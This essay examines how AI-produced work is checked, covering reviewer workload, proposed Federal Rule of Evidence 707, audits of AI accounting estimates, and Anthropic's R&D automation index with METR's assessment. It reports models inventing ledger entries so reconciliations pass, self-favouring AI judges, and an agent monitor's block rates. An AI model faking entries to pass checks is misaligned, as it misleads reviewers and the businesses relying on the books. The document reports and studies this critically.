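Review also now takes longer than drafting. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, by Tate and Yang, reports from an industry panel for business students in New Zealand. Someone with a generative AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Writers used to do about 80% of the work and reviewers 20%, and these shares have roughly reversed. These figures are practitioners' impressions, not measurements.

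Suppose a careful review takes four hours and drafting takes half an hour. It would then take eight reviewers to keep up with one person drafting full-time. A single reviewer would have only half an hour per report, or 36 seconds a page for a 50-page report. Tate and Yang heard that overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go", and that the junior staff who replace them may be more willing to trust the AI.

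Workload doesn't excuse every failure, though. At five minutes each, checking EY's 27 references would have taken about two and a quarter hours. Deloitte's final report had at least 141 footnotes, which would have taken about 12 hours to check at the same rate, a small part of the work on an A$439,000 contract.

In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins argues that organisations should count the checking time before they claim a saving. A tool that saves ten minutes of drafting and adds fifteen minutes of checking has moved the work to someone else, usually someone more experienced. That may be worthwhile, but the organisation should know it is happening.

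He also gives examples of reviews that failed for other reasons. A Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented cases in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft was filed. His catch rate made no difference because his corrections never reached the court. Hopkins therefore wants each approval tied to a specific version of the document.

In another case, someone filed AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the documents. Comparing a document with outside sources, as these lawyers did and as Crawford's readers did by asking her about her books, is a much stronger check than rereading fluent text more slowly.

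### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on reliable methods, including when the expert relies on AI. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, for instance through a technician who typed in the question and printed the answer. A committee of judges and lawyers proposed Rule 707 to close this gap.

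Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the latest draft. It applies to a product of AI that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The party offering the evidence must establish that:

- it will help the judge or jury decide the case
- it rests on "sufficient facts or data"
- reliable principles and methods produced it
- those principles and methods were reliably applied to the facts.

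A party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. Facts that a court can accept without proof would be exempt.

In the accompanying draft note, the committee tells judges to ask whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce its output and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. Ranson's use of Copilot would have done badly on all three, though Rule 707 would not have applied, because he testified as an expert and the case was in a state court.

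The note also argues that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. A party can overcome this by having an expert explain the system's training and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. This is close to London's view that careful tests can justify relying on a system nobody fully understands.

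The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, responded to similar concerns by saying that courts can already admit AI evidence without an expert. If she is right, the rule would add a test where there may now be none.

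Critics also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness searched for cases in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true if the criminal cases involve other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, or never produce a published opinion.

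Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated", was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that, taken literally, it would include any computer printout. The new draft instead refers to artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That could still include a simple sales forecast in a spreadsheet.

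The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. On 7 May 2026 it revised the text but decided not to advance it yet because it wanted to hear from technology experts on whether the rule is needed. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* gives October 2026 as the date of the symposium with those experts. The committee would have to publish the new version for further comment before advancing it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

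## Company accounts: how auditors test estimates and word their assurance

A company can't leave an item out of its accounts just because it is hard to measure, whereas a judge can exclude an unreliable AI estimate from a trial. If customers owe the company £10 million and some of them won't pay, it must publish an estimate of the loss. An independent auditor then tests the estimate and gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole. Auditors were checking other people's figures long before AI, and their standards are unusually specific about what counts as a check.

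### Where AI produces accounting figures

Many AI-produced figures in accounts begin as small bookkeeping decisions. For example, software reads a payment to a taxi firm and proposes recording it in an account such as travel. The totals of these accounts go into the financial statements. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a larger role, in which AI agents calculate accruals, which are costs a company has incurred but not yet recorded, and prepare the ledger entries for them.

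Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied how accountants use generative AI by surveying 277 accountants and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Closing normally took about 22 days, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), so they saved roughly a third of the time.

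Their ledgers were also 12% more detailed. Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI’s impact on CPAs* explains that this measure counts the different accounts people used. It is weak evidence of quality, because software that randomly spread taxi fares over five accounts would also raise the count. The firms had also chosen to use AI, so better-run firms may have adopted it first. Choi and Xie planned an experiment to address this, and in a small pilot, accountants randomly given AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

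The software attached a confidence score to each suggestion. According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants tended to step in when the score fell, while junior staff more often accepted suggestions the software flagged as uncertain. Experienced accountants also used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which need more judgment. Entries that the software matched confidently also need checking, as with the injury records, and Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, recommends doing so.

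### Models that keep the books

In 2025, the New York start-up Penrose tested whether AI models could keep a company's books over many months. Its AccountingBench used a year of records from a real software company and compared the models' balances with a certified accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the best models were within 1% after the first month but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Uncorrected mistakes carry over into the next month's opening balance, and the models struggled to go back and fix theirs.

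Some models also invented entries to make reconciliations pass. A reconciliation compares the ledger with another record, such as a bank statement. Suppose the ledger shows £103,000 in the bank and the statement shows £100,000. A made-up expense of £3,000 makes the two agree, but the books now contain both the original error and a false expense. A reviewer who checked only whether the reconciliation passed would think the books had improved.

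Penrose develops AI for accounting, so it could benefit from showing that general-purpose models fall short. The models it tested are also old by now. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 160 month-end tasks from ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. On 58% of the tasks, no model gave a fully correct answer in any attempt.

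These tasks are probably harder than ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers selected material on which three leading models had scored poorly. The models also couldn't ask anyone questions, which a junior accountant would do. The companies behind the test have relevant commercial interests. Mercor, which sells expert-made training data to AI developers, built it with Ramp, a finance software company.

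The leading models usually found the right documents and then misapplied them. In one practice task, a law firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when it should have recorded them as an advance to a client. Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of zero in both the advances account and the supporting ledger, reported that they reconciled, and took the match as evidence that the accounts needed no correction.

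Benchek and colleagues also report that no model got more than 2.6% of tasks fully right in all eight attempts. This probably understates the models' consistency, because the AI system that marked the answers wrongly rejected 21 of the 820 criteria that human experts judged the answers to have met. If it made these mistakes at random, a perfect model would get full marks in all eight attempts on only about one in eight tasks with ten criteria. The effect would be smaller if the mistakes recurred on the same criteria, as they may well do. The mistakes have little effect on the average score of 56.4%.

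Results from software vendors can be harder still to interpret. DualEntry's *AI Accounting Benchmark* gives Claude Opus 4.6 38.6%, but the company's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* gives the model 80.2%. DualEntry may have changed the tasks or the model's settings between the two, so neither score means much without a description of the test.

### Three ways to test an estimate

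The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, covers estimates in ISA 540. AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*, the Philippine edition, reprints its text. An accounting estimate is an amount of money that nobody can measure precisely when the company prepares its accounts. The auditor's aim is to find out whether the estimate is reasonable under the accounting rules. She must use at least one of three approaches:

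- test how management made the estimate, including its method, assumptions and data
- develop her own estimate or range
- obtain evidence from events up to the date of her report.

The greater the risk of a serious error, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence must be. She also must not design her tests to favour evidence that supports the company's figure.

Suppose customers owe a company £10 million on 31 December. An AI model estimates from their payment histories that they will never pay £420,000 of it. The finance director approves this figure, and the company deducts it in its accounts as a provision for bad debts.

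An opaque model prevents an auditor from testing much of how a company made its estimate. She can check the model's data against the invoices, run the model again and find out whether anyone adjusted the result. But the IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, a flowchart of the three approaches to testing estimates, shows that she must also address whether the important assumptions are appropriate and consistent with one another. If the model's assumptions about late-paying builders are spread across millions of internal weights, she can't examine them directly. She can change an invoice from 10 days late to 90 in the model's input and see whether the expected loss rises, but this tests only the changes she thinks to try.

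The auditor must look for signs of management bias, for example by asking whether the company ran several versions of the model and published the lowest estimate.

The auditor can still make an independent estimate without using the model. She might group the debts by how late they are and apply the company's usual loss rates to each group.

| How late | Amount owed | Loss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
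| Not yet due | £7,000,000 | 1% | £70,000 |
| 1–30 days | £1,800,000 | 4% | £72,000 |
| 31–90 days | £800,000 | 20% | £160,000 |
| Over 90 days | £400,000 | 60% | £240,000 |
| Total | £10,000,000 | | £542,000 |

Suppose plausible loss rates give an auditor a range of £480,000 to £610,000 for a company's provision. The IAASB allows her to include only amounts that she considers reasonable and can support with evidence. The company's own figure is £420,000, which is £60,000 below the bottom of the range, so she would normally treat at least £60,000 as a misstatement.

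The model might still be right. Its estimate may reflect that the customer with the largest overdue debt has started paying again, which the auditor's table ignores. The company could settle the matter by showing her evidence of those payments, but it may not know what the model's estimate was based on. Both estimates could also be wrong if they use the same bad data. For example, if bookkeeping software recorded the wrong due dates, the auditor's table would repeat the error unless she checked the dates against the invoices.

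The auditor can also wait to see what customers pay. An opaque model does not affect this test either, but her time is limited. Suppose she signs her report on 15 March, when customers have paid £9.2 million of the £10 million they owed. Customers in liquidation owe £450,000 of the remaining £800,000, and their liquidators expect to pay nothing, so the known losses already exceed the provision.

She must take into account anything that changed after 31 December. If one of those customers owed £60,000 and failed only because of a fire in February, the liquidations would provide evidence about the December position for only £390,000, which by itself would no longer contradict the company's £420,000.

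Ten weeks is often long enough to learn whether unpaid invoices will be paid, but not whether 25-year mortgages will be repaid. Banks' estimates of loan losses can also depend on economic forecasts, which IAASB's *ISA 540 Expected Credit Loss Illustrative Examples* treats as a separate case. For many long-term loans, the auditor must rely mainly on the first two routes, and an opaque model makes the first much harder.

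The IAASB also requires her to look at how earlier estimates turned out. Suppose the same model had predicted losses of £380,000, £400,000 and £410,000 in the previous three years, and the actual losses were £470,000, £500,000 and £515,000. Each prediction was about a fifth too low. If this year's prediction is too low by the same proportion, losses will be about £525,000, close to her own estimate of £542,000.

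The auditor could discover this bias without understanding the model, as both London, and Durán and Formanek, would expect. But the comparison would not help her much if the company had replaced the model last summer. The comparison is also meant to show her where this year's risks are, not to condemn old estimates that were reasonable when the company made them.

### When the company's own review counts

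Auditors call the finance director's approval a control, a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors. Under ISA 540, the auditor can treat the provision as less risky because of this control only if she has tested whether it works. The more she relies on the control, the more persuasive her evidence must be.

In a 2013 practice alert, the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, warned auditors that a sign-off on its own provides little or no evidence that a review was effective.

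To test the director's review, the auditor would ask what he compared the figure with and how large a difference would have made him investigate. Suppose he compares each provision with the previous year's and investigates changes of more than 10%. The provision rose about 2%, from £410,000 last year to £420,000 this year, so he approved it. He could follow this procedure carefully every year without noticing that the model's estimates are always a fifth too low.

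### AI in the auditor's own work

Audit firms also use AI, for example to flag unusual ledger entries. In June 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including some that use AI. The firms had processes for certifying tools before auditors used them, but they did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality and mostly monitored how much staff used them. Usage is a poor measure of quality, since auditors might use a tool often because it saves time rather than because it finds errors.

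The FRC published guidance alongside the review. The guidance worked through an example of an AI tool for choosing which ledger entries to test and explained what firms should document about such tools.

In the United States, new PCAOB requirements on technology-assisted data analysis in general, including AI and other tools, apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They include checks on the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and gave to its auditor. A July 2024 PCAOB staff paper on generative AI reported that firms held staff responsible for work they did with AI and expected supervisors to review it like any other work. If so, they were relying on ordinary review to catch a new kind of error.

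Auditors can also give AI too little weight. For their 2022 article *Man Versus Machine*, Benjamin Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's complex estimate. Some auditors were told that the evidence came from a human specialist, others that it came from their firm's AI system. Those told it came from AI proposed smaller adjustments to the client's figure, especially when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

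This seems to conflict with Choi and Xie's finding, reported in MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, that accountants tended to follow AI suggestions even for uncertain transactions. Convenience may explain the difference. A bookkeeper who accepts a suggested account has finished the task, but an auditor who acts on an AI system's estimate must confront a client. A human specialist could meet the client with the auditor and defend the number.

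If the company's auditor reacted the same way, she might ask for a smaller increase in the bad-debt provision because the £542,000 figure came from her firm's AI. A second estimate is therefore useful only if she is willing to act on it.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is a stated level of confidence in a figure, given by someone independent of whoever produced it and based on defined tests. Accountants offer two levels of assurance.

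| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Common use | Audit of annual accounts | Review of half-year accounts |
| Typical work | Detailed tests of records and estimates, often with outside evidence | Mainly questions to management and comparisons between figures |
| Typical wording | "In our opinion, the financial statements give a true and fair view" | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the accounts are materially wrong |

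The second wording makes sense only if readers know how much the accountant checked, since an accountant who checks less will usually find fewer problems. Reports that give limited assurance therefore normally explain that the work was much narrower than an audit.

Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, and auditing standards do not give it a percentage. It covers only material misstatements, those large enough to influence readers' decisions. Suppose the company makes a profit of £5 million and the auditor sets the threshold at 5% of that, or £250,000. She would ask the company to correct the £60,000 error in the provision. If it refused and she found no other errors, she could still give the accounts a clean opinion.

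A clean opinion therefore doesn't establish that the provision is right, and it isn't an endorsement of the model. Neither level of assurance guarantees that the company will survive or that its customers will pay. A document can have "assurance" in its title and provide neither level, as Deloitte's report for the Australian government did.

A third type of report, from an agreed-upon procedures engagement, is often more useful for a single figure. The accountant carries out specified tests and reports the results without giving overall assurance. For example, she might report that she compared 200 randomly chosen due dates with the invoices and found three differences. A reader could work out that the error rate among all the dates is probably between about 0.3% and 4.3%, then decide whether that is low enough.

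### What readers infer

Organisations might leave out a margin of error because they fear admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants saw only a number, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the number was uncertain.

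People in the experiments noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their sources only slightly less. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A company would therefore probably lose little trust by writing "£542,000, with a likely range of £480,000 to £610,000". It might lose more by writing that the true amount could be higher or lower, which also tells readers less. The experiments used topics such as immigration and global warming, so readers may react differently to a range that an AI system produced.

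Admitting that AI was involved seems to do more damage. In 13 experiments for their 2025 article *The Transparency Dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people and organisations that disclosed using AI were trusted less than those that didn't. This happened with several wordings of the disclosure, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was greater when somebody else exposed the use of AI, so a company that doesn't disclose it keeps more trust only until someone finds out.

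Readers can't easily tell whether AI helped produce a figure. In *Client Suspicion of AI-Assistance in Tax Professional Communications*, 145 American taxpayers read an email that was either written by a person or refined by AI, and they did not reliably recognise the signs of AI. A provision for bad debts gives readers even fewer clues, because it is a single number in a table.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi came close to testing the words "reviewed by a human" in their 2024 article *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK, participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to participants' assumption that AI had written the headlines without human supervision.

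If so, mentioning a human check should restore some trust, whatever the reviewer's catch rate. A better experiment would show people the same figure with different descriptions of the review, including a measured catch rate, and test whether their trust increases with the quality of the review.

Some readers are sceptical of such claims. Simon's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* quotes a label from the German newspaper Express, which states that the editorial team "edited and checked" an AI-assisted article and names the responsible editor. The paper also cites a six-country survey in which only a third of people thought that journalists always or often check what generative AI produces. Even a newsroom that checks everything may therefore struggle to convince readers.

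The AI declaration in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) states that AI helped to label the paper's sources and that a person later confirmed the source checking. It adds that the paper claims no independent expert annotation or professional adjudication. It does not state how many of the AI's labels the person changed.

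## Anthropic's index of AI-led research: a figure about AI rated by AI

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude made the ratings behind this figure, and Anthropic compared them with ratings by its own staff. An auditor can compare a provision for bad debts with what customers later pay, but no later event will settle how much research Claude led, because the answer depends on what counts as leading.

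Anthropic says it publishes the figure to show how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that the company thinks AI's growing role could help labs build better models faster but also make those models harder to understand or control.

### What "leads" means

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch followed economists in breaking jobs down into tasks. Its researchers used a literature review and brainstorming to list over sixty tasks in AI research, then rated each from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI systems automate it. They called the list their best first attempt.

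Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main definitions for Anthropic's version of the scale, which runs from automation level 0 (AL0) to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL1 and AL2 | Less than at AL3 | Most of the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
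| AL5 | The whole task, from finding the problem to deploying a solution | Nothing |

Anthropic put more than 90% of its work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, just below the level that counts towards the headline figure.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether new training data improves a model's arithmetic. At AL3, she tells Claude which experiments to run, checks its code and decides what to do next. At AL4, she describes the question in two sentences, and Claude designs the experiments, runs them and writes up the results. If she plans the experiments herself but then leaves Claude to work alone for a day, two sensible people could rate the work differently.

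The scale also combines how much work AI does with how closely people supervise it. Work can move from AL3 to AL4 because Claude has become more capable, or because a busy supervisor has stopped checking each step. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some of the rise in the index could therefore reflect less supervision.

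The index alone can't distinguish between the two causes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes several measures that could help, including how researchers divide their time. If the index rose while researchers still spent as long checking each project, reduced supervision would be a less likely explanation.

### How Claude rated the work

In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic describes sampling staff, compiling roughly 15,000 tasks from their work, and grouping the tasks into 542 categories. A Claude research agent gathered evidence from internal records, such as Slack messages and documents, about how much AI contributed to each category. A separate Claude judge then assigned the automation levels.

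The model that collects the evidence doesn't also judge it, but both models are Claude, so they could share a tendency to give Claude too much credit. In their 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found a related tendency in language models, which preferred their own summaries to those of other models and people even when human judges thought them equally good. The models they tested are old and were judging the quality of work, not who did it, so the finding is a reason to test for bias rather than evidence of it.

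The records could also be biased towards Claude. An agent leaves a transcript of everything it does, but a researcher who spends an afternoon deciding which question to ask may leave only a one-line message. Even a fair judge would then see more of Claude's work than of the researcher's.

A change in the mix of work can also raise the index. Suppose a team does 100 tasks, of which Claude leads 10. Claude then makes one kind of experiment so easy that the team runs 20 more of them, all led by Claude. If an index counts tasks as they occur, it rises from 10% to 25% (30 of 120), although no kind of task has become more automated. To rule this out, a company would have to hold the mix of tasks constant between the two dates.

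### The comparison with employees

Employees rated their own areas of work without seeing the evidence Claude had collected. This makes the check much stronger than those in the published evaluations of Consult, whose reviewers started from the tool's own answers. Claude's case for a level could not sway the employees, and an employee who paid no attention would tend to lower the agreement rate. Employees also knew things about their work that never appeared in a Slack message.

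Claude and the employees chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Pairs of employees chose the same level only 35% of the time.

Random mistakes can explain why Claude agreed with employees more often than they agreed with each other. If employees often rate a level too high or too low and Claude rarely does, Claude will match each of them more often than they match one another.

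But random mistakes can't explain the whole gap if the employees are interchangeable and both percentages describe the same categories. Suppose that for every category, 59% of employees choose Claude's level, 19% choose the level above, 19% the level below and 3% something further away. The chance that two of them agree is then about

0.59² + 0.19² + 0.19² ≈ 42%

Any other spread of ratings that fits the 59% and the 97% would make pairs agree at least this often on average. The actual rate, 35%, is lower, so something else must have differed. Perhaps the pairs rated categories harder to judge, or there were so few pairs that chance lowered the rate. In either case, the 35% is not directly comparable to Claude's 59%.

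The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure can't distinguish well between good and bad ratings. If the employees rated a fair cross-section of the work, one who answered "AL3" every time without thinking would match Claude's rating for at least 64% of it and come within one level for more than 90%. The employees clearly did not all do this, since some pairs disagreed.

### Agreement and accuracy

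Even perfect agreement between Claude and the employees would not show that the ratings are right, because both could make the same mistake. Their sources also overlap. An engineer might write on Slack that "Claude basically did this one," which the research agent uses as evidence, and later rate her own work from the same impression.

People's impressions of what AI does for them can be badly wrong. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on tasks from their own projects. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. With AI, the developers took 19% longer, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, as IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") recounts.

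The tools in that trial are now obsolete, and today's developers may well be faster with AI. The evidence about self-assessment is more relevant here. However, an automation level is easier to judge than a time saving, because an employee can remember whether she wrote the experimental plan herself but can't observe how long the task would have taken without Claude.

People who had no part in the work would provide a better reference standard. Anthropic could give them complete records of a random sample of projects, let them interview the staff, and have them choose a level without seeing anyone else's rating. They would still disagree about borderline cases, but Anthropic could then publish how much of the 26% depends on those cases.

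### One boundary decides the headline

A one-level error on the six-level scale can change the 26% headline figure as much as a larger error. If Claude rates a category AL4 when it should be AL3, the error adds the whole category to the figure, just as it would if no AI had been involved. Rating a category AL2 when it should be AL3 doesn't change the figure.

Let *t* be the true share of work at AL4, *a* the share of lower-level work that Claude wrongly rates AL4, and *b* the share of AL4 work that it wrongly rates lower. The measured share is

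*m* = *t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a*

and the true share is therefore

*t* = (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

Suppose both error rates are 10% and Claude truly leads 20 of 100 equal pieces of work. Claude correctly rates 18 of them as AL4 and misses two. It also wrongly rates eight of the other 80 as AL4, so the measured share is 26%. The wrong AL4 ratings outnumber the missed ones because four times as much work falls below the boundary as above it. The table shows the true share for other invented error rates.

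| Lower-level work wrongly rated AL4 | AL4 work wrongly rated lower | True share if the index gives 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 10% | 15% |
| 2% | 30% | 35% |

The true share could therefore be higher or lower than the headline figure. The 97% agreement within one level does little to narrow the range, because every row could occur even if no rating were wrong by more than one level.

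These errors must have been rare in February, when the index was under 1%. If Claude had wrongly promoted 10% of lower-level work, the index would have been at least 10% even if Claude led nothing. The errors may have become more common since then if the share of work at AL3, close to the boundary, has grown.

The rise is probably real. If the true share had stayed at zero, Claude would have had to wrongly promote 26% of all the work in August. The size of the rise is less certain. Measuring it fairly requires using the same judge and instructions for both months, because a newer Claude model might rate the same evidence more generously.

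Anthropic could learn more from its existing ratings by counting how often Claude and the employees disagreed about AL4 in each direction. For example, if all 542 categories had equal weight and employees rated a random 200 of them, Claude might put 52 of the 200 at AL4 and the employees 44. Claude's share would then be four points higher, and subtracting that gap, as with the injury records, would lower the 26% to 22%. That would be a better estimate of how employees would have rated all the work, but it would still depend on their judgement.

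### The limits Anthropic stated

Anthropic calls the index a prototype and says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area the index covers. It also acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two more limits that the company mentioned, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

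Without a standard method, another lab's figure could differ from Anthropic's because that lab divided the work into different tasks or set a different threshold for AL4. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's suggestion that other labs could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. The validation matters more, because labs that copied the method would also copy any bias in it.

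Alongside the index, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its agents. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

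The low block rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything harmful, or that the monitor missed most of the harm. Anthropic could use seeded errors to find out which.

### METR's estimate of a different quantity

METR carried out a much deeper outside investigation at Anthropic, but it did not check the 26% figure. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. METR's staff interviewed employees and saw data on training methods and computing power, benchmark results for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

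The results appeared on 5 November. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The scores came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

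METR also concluded that progress in capabilities more generally was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) The wider range is sensible because a model can improve faster on benchmarks than on the work people want from it.

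The share of work that Claude leads and the speed of progress don't necessarily rise together. Suppose a project needs 100 days of human work, one after another. If Claude fully handles 26 days' worth of that work and nothing else changes, the project takes 74 days and goes about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude leads none of the work but helps people do every part in half the time, the project goes twice as fast with an index of zero.

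METR's account is closer to the second case. METR found that people remained in control and that much of the speedup came from using AI as a research assistant, although it expected fully autonomous contributions to matter more soon. A doubling of speed therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 26%.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the estimated acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can mark. Messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. For example, if scores rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the earlier rate was really 13 points a year, the factor is about 1.5.

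METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ruling out compute supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since better ideas from people could also have contributed. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends on other evidence, much of which readers can't see.

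In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to the Indian Express. That was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right if training runs or computing power limited the company's progress, but the 12-fold figure can't serve as an estimate of the overall speed-up.

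In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It cited the sample size, the survey's framing, questions that were not detailed enough, and its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

### When reviewers can see evidence that readers can't

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely and tell readers whether any finding depended heavily on removed material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

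Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other labs how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

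The argument has some force, because a detailed account of what makes AI research faster would be useful to competitors and could help them increase the risk. It also suits Anthropic commercially, as McCandlish acknowledged when he called the information commercially sensitive. But the same details could help the public judge the risk, and Anthropic had written in September that labs should keep the public's knowledge of AI development as close as possible to their own, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls for more transparency as AI begins to build itself*.

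METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Another competent team could therefore reach a different conclusion from the same material, so readers lose more by not seeing it than they would if it pointed clearly in one direction. METR acknowledges in its summary that the public must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, given how much is at stake.

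Readers have some reason to trust that judgement, because METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. However, Chan and Huamani report that AI companies give METR access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research. A reviewer who needs a company's cooperation next year has some incentive not to offend it, even without a fee. Investors as well as safety researchers had an interest in the result, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November.

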